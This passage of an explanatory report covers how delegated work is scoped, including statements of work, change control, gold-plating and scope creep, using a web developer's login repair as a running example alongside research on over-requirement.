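# Gold-plating, scope creep and zones of acceptance: how people judge the limits of a delegated task, and what AI agents can borrow

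## Delegating a task and the limits that go unstated

Delegation means having someone else carry out a task on one's behalf, as when a homeowner hires a builder or a company puts a manager in charge of a branch. Economists and lawyers call whoever sets the task the principal and whoever acts for the principal the agent. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), which condenses US case law into rules, two people become principal and agent when one shows that the other is to act on his behalf and under his control, and the other agrees. The Ninth Circuit's *4.4 Agent and Principal*, a definition for juries in federal courts in the western United States, allows for oral agreements and unpaid agents.

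Lawyers use the word "agent" more narrowly than economists do. James and Johnson (2001) explain in *Why Are There Explicit Contracts of Employment?* that an agent in law does business with third parties in the principal's name, for instance by signing a lease. Economists typically require only that the principal leave the agent some discretion, such as the choice of how to do the job. The wider sense fits most delegated work, since a builder or a programmer seldom signs anything for the client but makes dozens of choices that the client will have to live with.

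An agent's mandate is the task and the authority that goes with it, stated or implied. Scope is the results and the work that fall within the mandate. Stanford University's guidance on software projects uses the project management profession's definition of scope, which is roughly the work a team must do to deliver a product with the specified features. The guidance makes the project manager responsible for ensuring that the team does that work and no other work.

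### A login error, due Friday

Suppose a small shop sells online, and customers who try to log in get an error message. The owner writes to a web developer: "Fix the login error on our website by Friday." The developer finds the fault in about an hour. While looking for it, she notices three other problems. The site accepts passwords like "1234". The database is slow, so every page takes several seconds to load. The login page has misaligned buttons and two different fonts. The owner hasn't mentioned any of these problems and may not know about them.

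The message specifies what to repair and when, but not whether the developer may take the site offline for an hour, whether the login has to work in old browsers, or what she should do if the same fault has also broken the password reset page for customers. She has an administrator's account because the repair requires one, and it lets her change anything on the site. Her mandate ends somewhere between the request and this much wider access, but the message doesn't specify where.

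### Why instructions are always partial

A longer message would have helped, up to a point. But listing every part of the site, with a permission beside each, would take the owner longer than the repair takes the developer. The owner would also have to understand how the site works, which is the knowledge the shop is paying for. *The Nature of the Firm* (Coase, 1937) counts the cost of negotiating and concluding contracts among the reasons firms exist. An employee agrees once to follow directions within certain limits, and that agreement replaces a long series of separate bargains.

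Coase's other reason was that forecasting is difficult. The longer a contract runs, the less the buyer can know about what he will want from the supplier, and the less sense it makes for him to commit himself. The supplier may not mind which of several courses he takes, but the buyer does, and he doesn't yet know which he will prefer. So the parties describe the service in general terms and the buyer settles the details later. Coase thought this mattered much more for labour than for goods, because someone buying goods can usually state the main items in advance. The login repair is labour in this sense, even though it lasts only a few days, because the developer has to look before she or the owner knows what the fault is.

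Even an owner with unlimited time and perfect foresight could not put every limit into words. The philosopher John Searle imagined a diner who orders a steak with fried potatoes and takes it for granted that the waiter will not deliver the meal to his house or encase the steak in concrete. The diner mentions neither point, yet a waiter who brought the steak in concrete would not have carried out the order. Recanati (2002) explains in *The limits of expressibility* that the assumptions behind an order have no definite number, and that spelling one out takes more words, which rest on further assumptions. If the owner adds "and don't change anything else", the developer has to work out whether restarting the server counts as a change. More detail narrows the gap between what the principal writes and what the principal means, but never closes it.

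Software companies complain about the gap. Méndez Fernández, Wagner and colleagues (2016), in *Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering*, surveyed 228 companies in ten countries about requirements, the statements of what a system must do. Respondents picked the five most critical problems from a list of 21. Incomplete or hidden requirements came first, named by 109 companies (48%), ahead of poor communication between the project team and the customer, named by 93. Fixing a plan early does not seem to have made the complaint go away. Among large firms, 14 of the 30 that worked this way named incomplete requirements, against 17 of the 39 that used agile methods, in which teams work in short cycles and revise as they go. These groups are small, and the survey recorded what people found troublesome, not how much their documents left out.

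### Three readings of the request

Faced with a partial instruction, the developer has to interpret it, and she could do so in at least three ways.

On a literal reading, she does what the words require and stops. The error message disappears by Friday, the rest of the site stays as it was, and the owner hears nothing about the passwords. The owner can predict this kind of work and check it easily. But it can also fail to solve the owner's problem, because the developer could simply hide the message and leave customers still unable to log in. In another of Searle's examples, a person who is told to cut the grass and rushes out and stabs it with a knife has not obeyed.

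If the developer reads the request as broadly as possible, she takes it to mean that the owner wants a better website, and she improves as much as she can. She tightens the password rules, tunes the database and tidies the page. Each change may be an improvement on its own. But the new password rules could lock out customers whose passwords are too short, and work on the database puts the shop's order records at some risk. The extra work may also delay the repair past Friday. The owner has to check, and perhaps pay for, changes whose purpose he doesn't know, and he may already have hired a designer to redo the page. Project managers call such extras gold-plating.

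The developer's remaining option is to ask what a reasonable client who sent this message would expect. She fixes the cause of the error and tests that customers can log in again. If the same fault has broken the password-reset page, she fixes that too, since a customer locked out by it still can't log in. She leaves the database and the layout alone. In her reply she mentions the weak passwords, because they put customers at risk, and lets the owner decide what to do about them.

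In *Logic and Conversation*, the philosopher Paul Grice (1975) described this expectation as part of cooperation in general. He was mainly interested in how people understand more than a speaker literally says, but he drew parallels with practical work. Someone who is mending a car and needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, "rather than two or six". Help should also suit the stage of the work. A cook who is still mixing ingredients doesn't need an oven cloth yet, and a faster database might likewise be more welcome next month. Finally, a helper should make clear what he is contributing, which in the shop's case means telling the owner what has changed.

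Grice was less sure about his rule against giving too much information. Saying more than necessary perhaps only wastes time, though it may also mislead listeners into looking for a point in the extra information. The objection to unnecessary work is stronger, because the owner can ignore an extra sentence but has to run his shop on an altered database.

A reasonable client's expectations depend partly on the customs of the trade. For bug fixes, *A Fine-grained Data Set and Analysis of Tangling in Bug Fixing Commits* (Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues, 2020) provides some figures. It covers 2,328 bugs that programmers fixed in 28 Java projects. The fixes came in 3,498 commits (sets of changes that a programmer saves together) and touched almost 290,000 lines. Four researchers independently labelled each line by what it did. Only 25.1% of the changed lines corrected the bug, while 39.6% were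 tests and 14.0% were documentation. Just 2.9% of the commits included unrelated improvements to the program itself, and 7.8% included refactoring, which means tidying code without changing what it does.

By this custom, a fix includes much that isn't stated in the request to "fix the error", especially tests, but very little general improvement. The figures for improvements may be low because programmers make them separately, not because they refrain from making them. If a programmer noticed a slow database and sped it up in a separate commit, the study would not have counted that as part of the fix. It is also hard to tell where a fix ends. In the program's own code, the labellers could not agree on 14.3% of the lines, mostly because they differed over whether a change belonged to the fix. If researchers disagree that often with the finished work in front of them, a developer and a shop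 owner can easily disagree in good faith.

### Acting unasked and acting on request

Suppose the owner writes again on Thursday, "Please speed up the database too." The question is now whether the developer will follow an instruction, rather than how far she can go without one.

Delegation involves two limits that people easily confuse. The limit of initiative is what an agent may do without being told, and the limit of obedience is what an agent will do when told. Norms against gold-plating and the law on an agent's authority both deal with the limit of initiative. The limit of obedience corresponds to what Herbert Simon called the zone of acceptance, the range of orders that an employee follows without judging each on its merits. Chester Barnard had earlier called it the zone of indifference. A single American Law Institute rule includes two corresponding duties, requiring an agent to act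 only within the authority the principal has actually given and to comply with the principal's lawful instructions. The duty to comply corresponds only loosely to the zone of acceptance, because the duty concerns what agents owe and the zone concerns what employees actually accept.

Either limit can be wide while the other is narrow. Suppose the developer is a freelancer working for a fixed price, and the owner has told her to do whatever it takes to get the login working. She may replace the whole login program without asking, but when the message about the database arrives on Thursday, she can decline or name a price for the extra work. Now suppose she is a junior employee of the shop. The owner can move her from the login to the database and then to packing parcels, and she will do each without argument. But the shop has a rule that nobody changes the live website without the owner's approval,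 so she may not even correct a spelling mistake there on her own initiative.

The contrast between the two workers reflects a general difference between contracting and employment. According to James and Johnson, a firm and an independent contractor typically agree on the contractor's tasks in advance, while an employer directs employees as the work proceeds and may assign them tasks that the contract and the law don't address. Simon's *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship* (1951) presents a mathematical model of the choice between a sales contract and an employment contract, and of the limits that the parties would rationally place on the employer's authority.

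Confusing the two limits leads to predictable mistakes. The junior employee might reason that rebuilding the database is part of her job because the owner could have told her to do it and she would have agreed. She would be mistaking her willingness to obey for permission. The owner makes the opposite mistake if he sees the freelancer replace the login program unasked and concludes that she will take on any other work he asks for.

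### How good is good enough

Even if both limits are clear and the developer knows to repair only the login, she still has to decide when to stop. The login might work for nearly every customer but fail in one old browser, or it might work for everyone after a four-second delay.

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon proposed that people often divide outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, and stop at the first satisfactory option. Psychologists call the dividing line the aspiration level. Economists had usually assumed that a rational person compares all the options and picks the best, but Simon saw no evidence that people can do the necessary calculations when a choice is at all complex. Someone selling a house might regard $15,000 as acceptable and take the first offer above it. He would prefer $25,000 to $16,000, but offers tend to come one at a time, and he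 has to answer each before he sees the next. Chess players similarly look for a good move rather than the best one. Simon tried this on two middle-game positions and found that he could get by with examining fewer than 100 lines of play, out of roughly 10^24 legal sequences of sixteen moves.

A result may have to be satisfactory in several respects at once. In Simon's notation, an outcome with values V1, V2 and so on is good enough when each Vi is at least as high as its own threshold ki. The shop owner's thresholds might be that customers can log in, that this happens by Friday, and that the bill stays under some amount. Under this rule a surplus in one respect does not make up for a shortfall in another, so a very fast login that arrives the following Monday is not good enough. Much of what goes wrong on the maximal reading is a shortfall of this kind.

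Simon's house seller knows his own aspiration level, but an estate agent who sells the house for him has to find it out. The developer is in the agent's position. She has to meet the shop's thresholds, but the owner has stated only one, the deadline. Her own standards are a poor guide, because she may take more pride in the code than the owner would pay for, or have three other clients waiting.

The thresholds can also change. Simon suggested that a person's aspiration level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find. In delegated work, the agent usually learns how hard the task is before the person who assigned it does. If a proper repair turns out to need two weeks, the owner might gladly accept a workaround by Friday, but he can't lower his standard until he knows about the difficulty. The developer must either ask him or estimate what he would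 accept if he knew.

The rest of this report starts with written scope documents and the norms against unrequested extras. It then covers the law of authority, obedience at work, incomplete contracts and how employees work out what their principals want. It ends with AI agents (AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps) and what they can borrow from the earlier topics.

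## Statements of work and change control

The shop owner and the developer can settle the limits of the login repair before it starts by writing a statement of work, a contract document that sets out what the supplier must deliver, by when, and how the client will decide whether to accept it. One page is enough for a job this small. Suppose the developer charges $100 an hour, expects the job to take eight hours (including the hour she has already spent finding the fault), and offers to do it for a fixed $800.

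### What goes into the document

The deliverables are what the owner will receive: a working login on the live site, a working password-reset page, and a short note listing what the developer changed. The exclusions are related work that the owner might reasonably expect but the price doesn't cover, in this case the password rules, the speed of the database and the look of the login page.

Larson and Larson (2009), in *Top five causes of scope creep ... and what to do about them*, recommend listing what is out of scope as well as what is in, even though anything missing from the deliverables is already outside the job. In their case study, a company called New Energy installs software to calculate sales commissions. The project didn't include changes to other systems, such as the general ledger (the company's central accounting record), but the project manager hadn't made this clear. During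 installation, a developer and the head of accounts payable noticed the gap. The developer was ahead of schedule and offered to write something quickly, and the manager agreed. The work took longer than the developer expected, he never finished testing the commission software, and the company went live with errors in it. If the manager had listed the ledger as an exclusion at the start, the accounts staff could have objected while there was still time to budget for changing it.

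Assumptions are the facts on which the price and the date depend. The developer might assume that the fault lies in the shop's own code, not the hosting company's systems, and that she may take the site offline for half an hour after 10 p.m. If an assumption is false, she can reopen the price or the date without breaking the contract. Each assumption moves some risk to the owner, so he should read the list as carefully as the price.

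Acceptance criteria are the tests that decide whether the work is finished. They record the thresholds Simon described, which the owner had so far kept mostly in his head. A customer with the right password must be able to log in from a phone or a computer, using the current version of any of four named browsers. A customer with the wrong password must see a clear message, and a reset email must arrive within five minutes. The schedule requires the repair by 5 p.m. on Friday, the note by Monday, and the owner's own tests by the following Wednesday.

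### Method, result or aim

The developer's page describes results and leaves the method to her. The owner could have prescribed the method instead, or stated only a broad aim and asked her to propose the rest. US federal agencies have formal names for these choices. In 2006, DoD, GSA and NASA's *Federal Acquisition Regulation; Change to Performance-based Acquisition* added two of the definitions to the agencies' rulebook, the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR).

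In a detailed design document, the agency specifies how to do the work. For the login, it would name the lines of code to replace and the hour to restart the server. In a performance work statement, the agency describes the required outcome in measurable terms. *FAR Overhaul*, Part 37, the current text on buying services, requires this statement to leave out the method and the expected amount of effort. In a statement of objectives, which is shorter still, the agency states its overall aims, such as "customers can reach their accounts without phoning the shop", and each bidder responds with its own performance work statement.

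| | Detailed design document | Performance work statement | Statement of objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it contains | The method | Results and measurable standards | Overall aims |
| Who chooses the method | The agency | The contractor | The contractor, who also proposes the performance work statement |
| Does it bind the contractor? | Yes | Yes | No, only the resulting performance work statement does |
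| Who bears the risk that the method fails | Mostly the agency | Mostly the contractor | Mostly the contractor, once the agency has accepted the proposal |

Whoever chooses the method generally bears the risk that it fails. In *United States v. Spearin* (1918), the Supreme Court held that a contractor who must build to the owner's plans is not responsible for the consequences of defects in those plans. A contractor who chose the method cannot use this defence.

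The failure's cost to the contractor depends on the pricing. Under a fixed-price contract, the contractor pays for the extra hours. Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the government covers the contractor's costs up to a limit and the contractor can stop work at that limit, so the agency can spend the money and still lack the result. For services, Part 37's order of preference is fixed-price performance-based contracts, then performance-based contracts with other pricing, then all others.

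A statement of objectives carries a different risk for the agency. The objectives never become part of the contract, so the contractor owes only what the accepted performance work statement contains. If the shop owner wanted customers to be able to buy without phoning, but the developer's accepted proposal covers only the login, a broken checkout page is outside the job. To address part of this problem, Part 37 requires the agency to check that any performance standards a bidder proposes meet the agency's needs, decide how to measure them, and write both the standards and the measurements into the contract. Without a stated measurement, "a reset email arrives within five minutes" could mean once, in a demonstration, or 99 times out of 100.

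Since 2025 these rules have existed in two versions, the official code and a model text that virtually all agencies have adopted as an authorised departure from it. The model text comes from a rewrite of the whole FAR that began with an executive order in April 2025. OMB (2026), the White House budget office, calls the rewrite the most significant change to the regulation since its creation more than four decades ago. The FAR Council, which issued the model text, is now turning it into formal rules. *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*, by the law firm Wiley (2026), reports that the Council had proposed eight of a planned twelve by September 18, 2026 and had not said when it would finish. The June proposals included Part 37 and changed little in the 2025 text, according to Wiley's *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026). Neither round included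 Part 11, on describing what an agency needs, or Part 43, on changing contracts.

In the official code as of March 2026, *Subpart 11.1* (2026) still ranks performance-oriented documents above detailed designs. *FAR Overhaul*, Part 11, omits this ranking, but agencies must still state their needs as functions, performance or essential physical characteristics as far as practicable, and shouldn't dictate detailed designs too early. For services, the overhaul keeps the preference for results in full, with exceptions that include construction and architecture. It probably keeps the preference because Congress wrote it into law. The overhaul is meant to remove rules that no statute requires, and Koses (2025), in *FAR Class Deviation for FAR Part 37*, lists the statute behind this preference among those the new text keeps.

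The overhaul removed some of the drafting help. The older code lists the minimum contents of a statement of objectives. According to SamSearch, a commercial guide to procurement rules, these are purpose, scope or mission, period and place of performance, background, performance objectives and operating constraints. The new Part 37 has no such list. The overhaul also removed the standard clauses on time of delivery and moved the requirements for setting schedules to a separate companion guide. It kept the clauses on liquidated damages, which are sums a contractor agrees in advance to pay for being late. In *FAR Class Deviation for FAR Part 11* (2025), Koses advises contracting staff to identify a delivery schedule clearly because they will need one to enforce those clauses.

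### Adding the parts up

On larger jobs, a list of deliverables is not detailed enough to price or assign the work. Project managers therefore divide each deliverable into smaller and smaller parts until they reach work packages that one person or team can estimate and complete. The resulting tree is called a work breakdown structure. Larson and Larson pair it with the scope statement, following the 2008 edition of the *PMBOK Guide*, the Project Management Institute's handbook. They think people will understand the scope in different ways until someone has drawn up the tree.

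The developer's eight hours might be split into three for repairing the login, one for the password-reset page, two and a half for testing, one for moving the repair to the live site, and half an hour for the note. The testing time would include one hour for an automated test and an hour and a half for trying the four browsers.

Project managers apply the 100% rule to such a tree: the parts under each heading must add up to all of the work under that heading and nothing else. If the developer has forgotten to allow for backing up the site, she will have to do it in her own time or skip it. If she has planned half an hour for fixing the misaligned buttons, that work is outside the job because it belongs under no heading.

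The rule only tests whether the tree matches the scope that the parties agreed. If both parties forgot the password-reset page, every branch could add up and customers would still be unable to reset their passwords. A broad heading can also hide extra work, since nobody reading "repaired login, three hours" can tell whether it includes new fonts. Larson and Larson recommend tracing each requirement back to the business need behind it, and forward to the design and test that address it. The fonts would fail the backward check because they don't help customers log in.

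### Two changes to the login job

The agreed scope, price and dates form the baseline against which both sides measure progress. Change control is the procedure for altering it. Someone requests a change, the supplier estimates its effect on time, cost and risk, and a named person decides whether to accept it. If the change is approved, the parties revise the baseline, and someone records the outcome either way.

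On Tuesday the developer tells the owner that the site accepts passwords like "1234", and he replies, "Please fix that too." The request is too vague to price. Stanford University advises project managers not to treat a request as a real requirement until the requester has specified it fully, partly because writing it out may make a workaround look more attractive. So the developer asks whether he means only new passwords or existing customers' passwords too. Changing the existing ones would take six hours and might lock people out of their accounts. A rule for new passwords would take three hours, cost $300 and not delay Friday's deadline, though she would have to test the sign-up page again.

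The owner approves the smaller version by email. The baseline is now eleven hours and $1,100, still due Friday. The developer adds an acceptance test to check that the site rejects "1234" as a new customer's password. The developer also narrows the exclusion from "password rules" to "existing customers' passwords".

On Thursday he writes again: "Please speed up the database too." She asks how fast it needs to be, and he says product pages should load within two seconds. She estimates that the work would take twelve hours and cost $1,200. It would run until the following Wednesday, and a mistake could damage the shop's order records. After seeing the estimate, the owner decides against the work. This is why it makes sense to treat a request and its approval separately, even when both come from the same person.

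The developer's record of the two changes takes up two lines:

| Date | Request | Estimate | Decision | Baseline afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | New passwords need at least 12 characters | 3 hours, $300, no delay; retest sign-up | Owner approves | 11 hours, $1,100, Friday |
| Thursday | Product pages load within 2 seconds | 12 hours, $1,200, done next Wednesday; risk to order records | Owner refuses | Unchanged |

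The line about the refusal is worth keeping because it puts the estimate and the reason on file in case someone at the shop raises the slow pages again in the spring.

Some new work is a bug fix rather than a change, and Stanford's guidance is that business and technical staff should agree early on how to tell the two apart. If the reset email takes an hour to arrive, the repair has failed an acceptance test and the developer must correct it at her own expense. Adding the shop's logo to the email would be a change, and the owner should expect to pay for it.

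Federal contracts follow the same steps, with stricter rules about who decides. Under *FAR Overhaul*, Part 43, only a contracting officer acting within their authority may change a contract for the government. Other officials may not encourage the contractor to do work that would need such a change. A contractor who thinks an official has changed the job without a signed document must report it in writing as soon as possible. The government can then confirm the change, cancel it, or reply that it sees no change. This procedure catches an informal request before it turns into a dispute over who pays for work that was never formally ordered.

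Contracting officers should also price a change before making it if they can do so without harming the government's interests. If a large price increase is possible and time is short, they should at least negotiate a ceiling price, unless that is impractical. But they don't always need the contractor's consent, because most government contracts contain a clause that lets them order certain changes within the contract's scope. The contractor generally has to carry on with the changed work while the two sides negotiate a price adjustment. The freelance developer, by contrast, could have declined the database work.

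### Where written scope fails

Some statements of work fail because they use verbs with no natural end point, such as "support", "improve", "optimise" and "assist". If the statement of work had committed the developer to "support the owner with login problems", she might have expected to make one repair, while he might have expected six months of phone calls. Quality standards are harder to write down because each side takes its own for granted. The owner wouldn't think to ask for code that the next developer can read, and would realise he wanted it only when he hired one.

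Larson and Larson say that teams tend to fill such gaps either by building what they think is right or by going straight to the product's users and asking them. They consider both inappropriate. In the New Energy case, asking led to extra work when an analyst who was interviewing staff about screens agreed to build the sales director an extra web page because it was easy. They argue from experience, this one case and comments they gathered on LinkedIn, so their account shows how the problem can arise but not how often it does.

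More detail reduces these gaps but takes time to write. Suppose the owner and the developer each spend an hour on the statement of work, and the developer spends another two hours estimating the two changes. They have then spent four hours on paperwork for eleven hours of paid work, and she can't bill for her three. On a job that takes a year, the same care would take up a far smaller share of the time. OMB's case for rewriting the federal rules rests on a similar complaint, that "Federal acquisition should not be measured by how well people navigate paperwork."

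A slow procedure can also encourage the unapproved growth it is meant to prevent. If every correction to a label needs a form and a week's wait, people will correct labels without the form, and eventually they may stop using it for larger changes too. Larson and Larson list cumbersome change control among the causes of scope creep. They also describe the opposite failure, "scope kill", in which project managers reject beneficial changes because getting them approved is too much trouble.

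The usual remedy is to let small changes through without approval, and Stanford recommends stating in advance which ones the team may accept. The shop owner could allow any change that takes under half an hour and doesn't touch customer data, if the developer logs it. Eight such changes could still add up to half of the original job, so he would be wise to cap the total as well. In an emergency, Part 43 lets the contracting officer order a change by electronic message, but the officer must complete the standard form immediately afterwards.

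### Fixing the budget and letting the scope vary

One of the Larsons' LinkedIn correspondents thought that nobody can control scope creep, so a team should always work on the highest-priority features. Agile methods turn roughly this attitude into a procedure in which the client fixes the time and money, and the amount of work done can vary.

Suppose that after the login repair the owner hires the developer for two-week cycles of 20 hours, at $2,000 per cycle. They keep a backlog, a list of everything he might want, and he ranks it. He puts stronger passwords for existing customers first, at an estimated six hours, followed by faster product pages at twelve, the fonts and buttons at four, and gift cards at sixteen. In the first cycle she takes on the passwords and the product pages, a total of 18 hours. If the pages need sixteen hours instead of twelve, she doesn't ask for more money. She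 stops at 20 hours and shows him what works, and the unfinished work goes back on the list for him to rank again. If she finishes early, she starts on the fonts and buttons because they are next.

A new request therefore only takes up a place on the owner's list, and it needs no form. The developer still works within limits. She may suggest items, but only the owner ranks them, so she can't start on the gift cards first just because they interest her more. She also can't save time by skipping tests, because agile teams agree in advance what every item must pass to count as done. At the end of each cycle, the owner reviews the result and can stop paying.

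The owner gives up certainty in exchange. Nobody can promise him gift cards by Christmas, and he bears the risk that items take longer than the developer estimated. He also has to rank items and review work every two weeks, whereas under a fixed statement of work he could have waited until Friday. For a federal agency, such close contact carries a legal risk, because Part 37 bars agencies from supervising a contractor's staff as if they were government employees unless a statute allows it. Ordering and reviewing specific work doesn't by itself count as such supervision.

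Ranking the items also does little to define each one. In the survey by Méndez Fernández and colleagues, agile firms complained of incomplete requirements about as often as firms that planned everything early. And a fixed budget doesn't stop the developer from spending three of her twelve hours on a refinement the owner never asked for. He sees only that the faster product pages took the twelve hours she had estimated.

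## Gold-plating and scope creep

The developer's three-hour refinement is gold-plating, which means extras that the people doing the work add without being asked. Now suppose she adds nothing of her own, but the owner keeps messaging her with small requests, such as making the login page remember a customer's email address or putting the customer's first name in the reset email. Each request takes about twenty minutes, so she says yes. After nine of them, she has again spent three hours on work that isn't in any estimate. This is scope creep, in which a project's scope grows without approval, or without any adjustment of its time and budget.

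### Who starts it and who could stop it

Either way, the owner has paid for three hours that he could have used for something else. Gold-plating starts with the worker, and usually only the worker can stop it, because the client doesn't learn of the extra work until it's done. Scope creep often starts with the client, and then either side can stop it. The owner can ask what a request will cost, and the developer can give an estimate before agreeing. Often neither does, because no single request seems worth the trouble.

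At New Energy, the company in Larson and Larson's case study, scope creep began when the sales director asked for an extra web page and the analyst agreed to build it. The analyst then gold-plated the page by proposing a Flash component (a piece of interactive web graphics), which the sales director loved, so it became a requirement. Neither man had the authority to approve these additions, since the accounting department was paying for the system and the head of accounting had approved the plan.

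Writers disagree about what the terms cover. Larson and Larson treat gold-plating as one cause of scope creep, so they count the graphics as both. EBSCO's *Scope creep*, a reference article, applies the term to any change in a project's goals after its focus has been set, which would include changes that the client approved and paid for. The Institute of Project Management (2026), a training provider, limits the term to additions that nobody has properly evaluated or approved.

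Some cases are hard to classify even using the definitions in a single article. When New Energy's sales department announced a product line with a new commission structure, the head of accounting told the team to include it and still meet the deadline. Larson and Larson hold that an approved expansion isn't scope creep. But they also quote the *PMBOK Guide*, whose definition covers features that a team adds without addressing the effects on time and cost, and the new commission structure seems to fit.

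### Boehm's lists and the survey figures

In software engineering, the warning against gold-plating owes much to Barry Boehm, who studied project managers at the engineering company TRW. *A Prioritized Top-Ten List of Software Risk Items*, a course handout from Humboldt State University, reproduces one of his lists, with a tentative date of May 1988. Gold-plating is fifth on the list, and a continuing stream of requirements changes is sixth. Boehm kept both in the same places in *Software Risk Management* (1991).

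Boehm's remedies for gold-plating were "requirements scrubbing" (striking out requirements that aren't worth their cost), prototypes, cost-benefit analysis and designing to a fixed cost. For the stream of changes, he recommended setting a high threshold for accepting changes, postponing them to a later version, and designing the software so that a change in one part doesn't disturb the rest. Scrubbing only works on extras that someone has written down, which suggests Boehm was thinking of bloated specifications at least as much as a programmer's private additions. Later versions of the list change the meaning of gold-plating again. The University of Pittsburgh's *Boehm's Top Ten Risk Items* has "unnecessary perfectionism" in fifth place, which sounds more like polishing a requested feature for too long than adding an unrequested one.

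The ranking came from a survey of several experienced project managers. It reflects what worried them in the 1980s, but it can't show how often either problem occurs.

People usually look to the Project Management Institute (PMI) and its survey series, *Pulse of the Profession*, for how often scope creep occurs. PMI's *Why Complex Projects Fail* (2026) announced the 16th edition in May 2026. That edition is about complexity, and its headline result is that teams that handle complexity well are five times as likely to deliver successful projects. The figure in circulation for scope creep is 49% of projects. Agiled's *Project Management Statistics & Trends (2026)*, a software vendor's page, credits that figure to PMI but gives neither the year nor the question that respondents answered.

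The 49% is hard to interpret without knowing what the survey asked. Nearly every project would qualify under EBSCO's definition, and far fewer would under the Institute of Project Management's. A project that grew by an hour also counts the same as one that doubled. If the respondents were project managers describing their own projects, they had some reason to remember a late delivery as the client's fault. The figure is reasonable evidence that project managers find scope creep common, but it can't support a comparison between industries or a claim that the problem is getting worse.

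Boehm (1979), in *Software Engineering*, reported that a project's requirements changed by an average of 25% during development at one IBM software organisation, which produced roughly a million instructions a year. That figure includes changes that someone approved and budgeted for, so it is an upper limit on scope creep in those projects.

### What a gift costs

The professional norm against gold-plating covers extras that the client would like, and even extras that the developer doesn't charge for. This can seem ungracious. Suppose the developer thinks the shop's customers would enjoy signing in with their Google accounts, and she adds the feature as a surprise. She spends 6 hours building it and 2 hours testing it, and doesn't bill for any of them. But Google changes its technical rules from time to time, and some customers forget which way they signed up, so somebody has to spend about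 an hour a month keeping the feature working. Over two years the total is:

6 + 2 + (1 × 24) = 32 hours

At $100 an hour, the feature costs $3,200. The developer has donated $800 worth of work and committed the owner to the other $2,400. The six hours of building, probably the part she was thinking about when she had the idea, are less than a fifth of the total. The total depends heavily on maintenance. An extra that needed only ten minutes a month would come to 12 hours, and a one-off correction to a product description might need no further work.

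Steve McConnell, a writer on software projects, included developer gold-plating in his list of classic mistakes. In the passage that Coding Horror's *Gold Plating* quotes, he blames developers' fascination with new technology and points out that they must also test, document and support what they build. McConnell (1997) explains that programmers must attach late features as special cases because the team didn't design them together with the early ones. He cites an estimate from 1988 that late features typically cost 50 to 200 times as much as early ones. The difference is probably much smaller for a small website that the developer can update in minutes.

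The gift also carries a risk, which Boehm's method can price. He defined risk exposure as the probability of an unsatisfactory outcome times the loss if it happens:

RE = P(UO) × L(UO)

If there is a 2% chance that the new sign-in locks customers out for a weekend, and that would cost the shop $10,000, the expected loss is $200. The owner might accept that risk for a feature he wants, but here he doesn't know he is taking it.

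He also has to spend time learning how the extra feature works, explaining it to whoever answers customers' emails, and checking whether his privacy notice is still accurate. If he dislikes the feature, he can't simply remove it, because by then some customers may have no other way to sign in.

Finally, the developer has made a decision that belonged to the owner. The owner may have avoided Google deliberately, or may be planning to abolish customer accounts in the spring. The developer can't see such reasons from the code. EBSCO compares the problem to four crews who each build one wall of a house. If one crew shifts its wall by a few inches to improve it, the walls may not meet. Larson and Larson accordingly object to developers deciding on added functions, even valuable ones.

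### Why developers hold on to features

Some developers gold-plate because they want to practise a new technique, build the best possible version, or prepare for needs that may never arise. If they charge by the hour, extras also raise their income. Ofira Shmueli, Nava Pliskin and Lior Fink of Ben-Gurion University in Israel looked for less deliberate causes in a series of experiments. They treat "over-requirement" as another name for gold-plating, but they count a feature as excessive if it goes beyond what the customer or the market needs, whoever suggested it.

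Shmueli, Pliskin and Fink (2013), in *The Planning Fallacy as an Explanation for Over-Requirement in Software Development*, gave 75 engineering students an imaginary project to develop software for a robot that builds three towers out of blocks. The students saw a list of 16 possible features, five of which two course instructors had independently judged unnecessary. A separate group of ten students mostly agreed with the instructors. The researchers told a random half of the participants that they were on the development team and the rest that they were consultants on the same project. Everyone estimated how long each feature would take to develop, and half of each group also saw how long similar features had taken in the past. After the students had made their estimates, the researchers revealed that the project would last 18 hours and asked which features to include.

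The table gives the average number of unnecessary features, out of five, that each group kept.

| | Saw past development times | Did not see them |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 2.37 | 3.61 |
| Consultants | 1.11 | 1.53 |

Both differences were statistically significant, but the evidence was stronger for the difference between roles (F = 20.1, p < 0.001) than for the one between students who saw past times and those who didn't (F = 5.0, p < 0.05). Together, the two factors accounted for about 27% of the variation between students.

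The past times helped because the students were far too optimistic. Those who hadn't seen them thought all 16 features would take about 18 hours, so nearly everything seemed to fit, but similar features had taken 43.5 hours. Optimism can't explain the effect of role, though. Among students without past times, developers and consultants gave almost identical estimates (17.7 and 17.8 hours), yet the developers kept more than twice as many unnecessary features. Shmueli and colleagues suspect that the developers already felt some ownership of the features, although they had built nothing and had held the role for less than half an hour.

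Two other experiments tested whether working on a feature makes people value it more. Psychologists call this the IKEA effect, after the company's self-assembled furniture. Shmueli, Fink and Pliskin (2012), in *Over-Requirement in Software Development*, asked 212 students to rate features of a remote-banking system from 1 to 100. Each student then spent 10 or 30 minutes writing a specification for the same inessential feature and rated it again. The average rating rose from 70.77 to 78.11. Extra time alone made no difference, but its effect depended on the instructions. Students with brief instructions, and so more freedom, valued the feature more after 30 minutes than after 10, while those with detailed instructions valued it less.

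The rise of about seven points is suggestive, but every student worked on the feature. With no comparison group, the effect of the work can't be separated from the effect of thinking about the feature for longer. The students had also rated the feature at about 71 before working on it, so they can hardly have considered it useless.

Shmueli, Pliskin and Fink (2016), in *The Dark Side of Emotional Involvement in Software Development*, added a comparison. They analysed data from 84 students, who first ranked nine banking features by importance. One was an itemised expense report, chosen because the system didn't need it. The students then took responsibility for a feature, specified a feature, and put the scrambled lines of a feature's program in order. For each of these three tasks, students were randomly assigned to either the expense report or an account-balance page. Finally, the researchers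 told them management wanted to cut the project and asked them to rank the features again.

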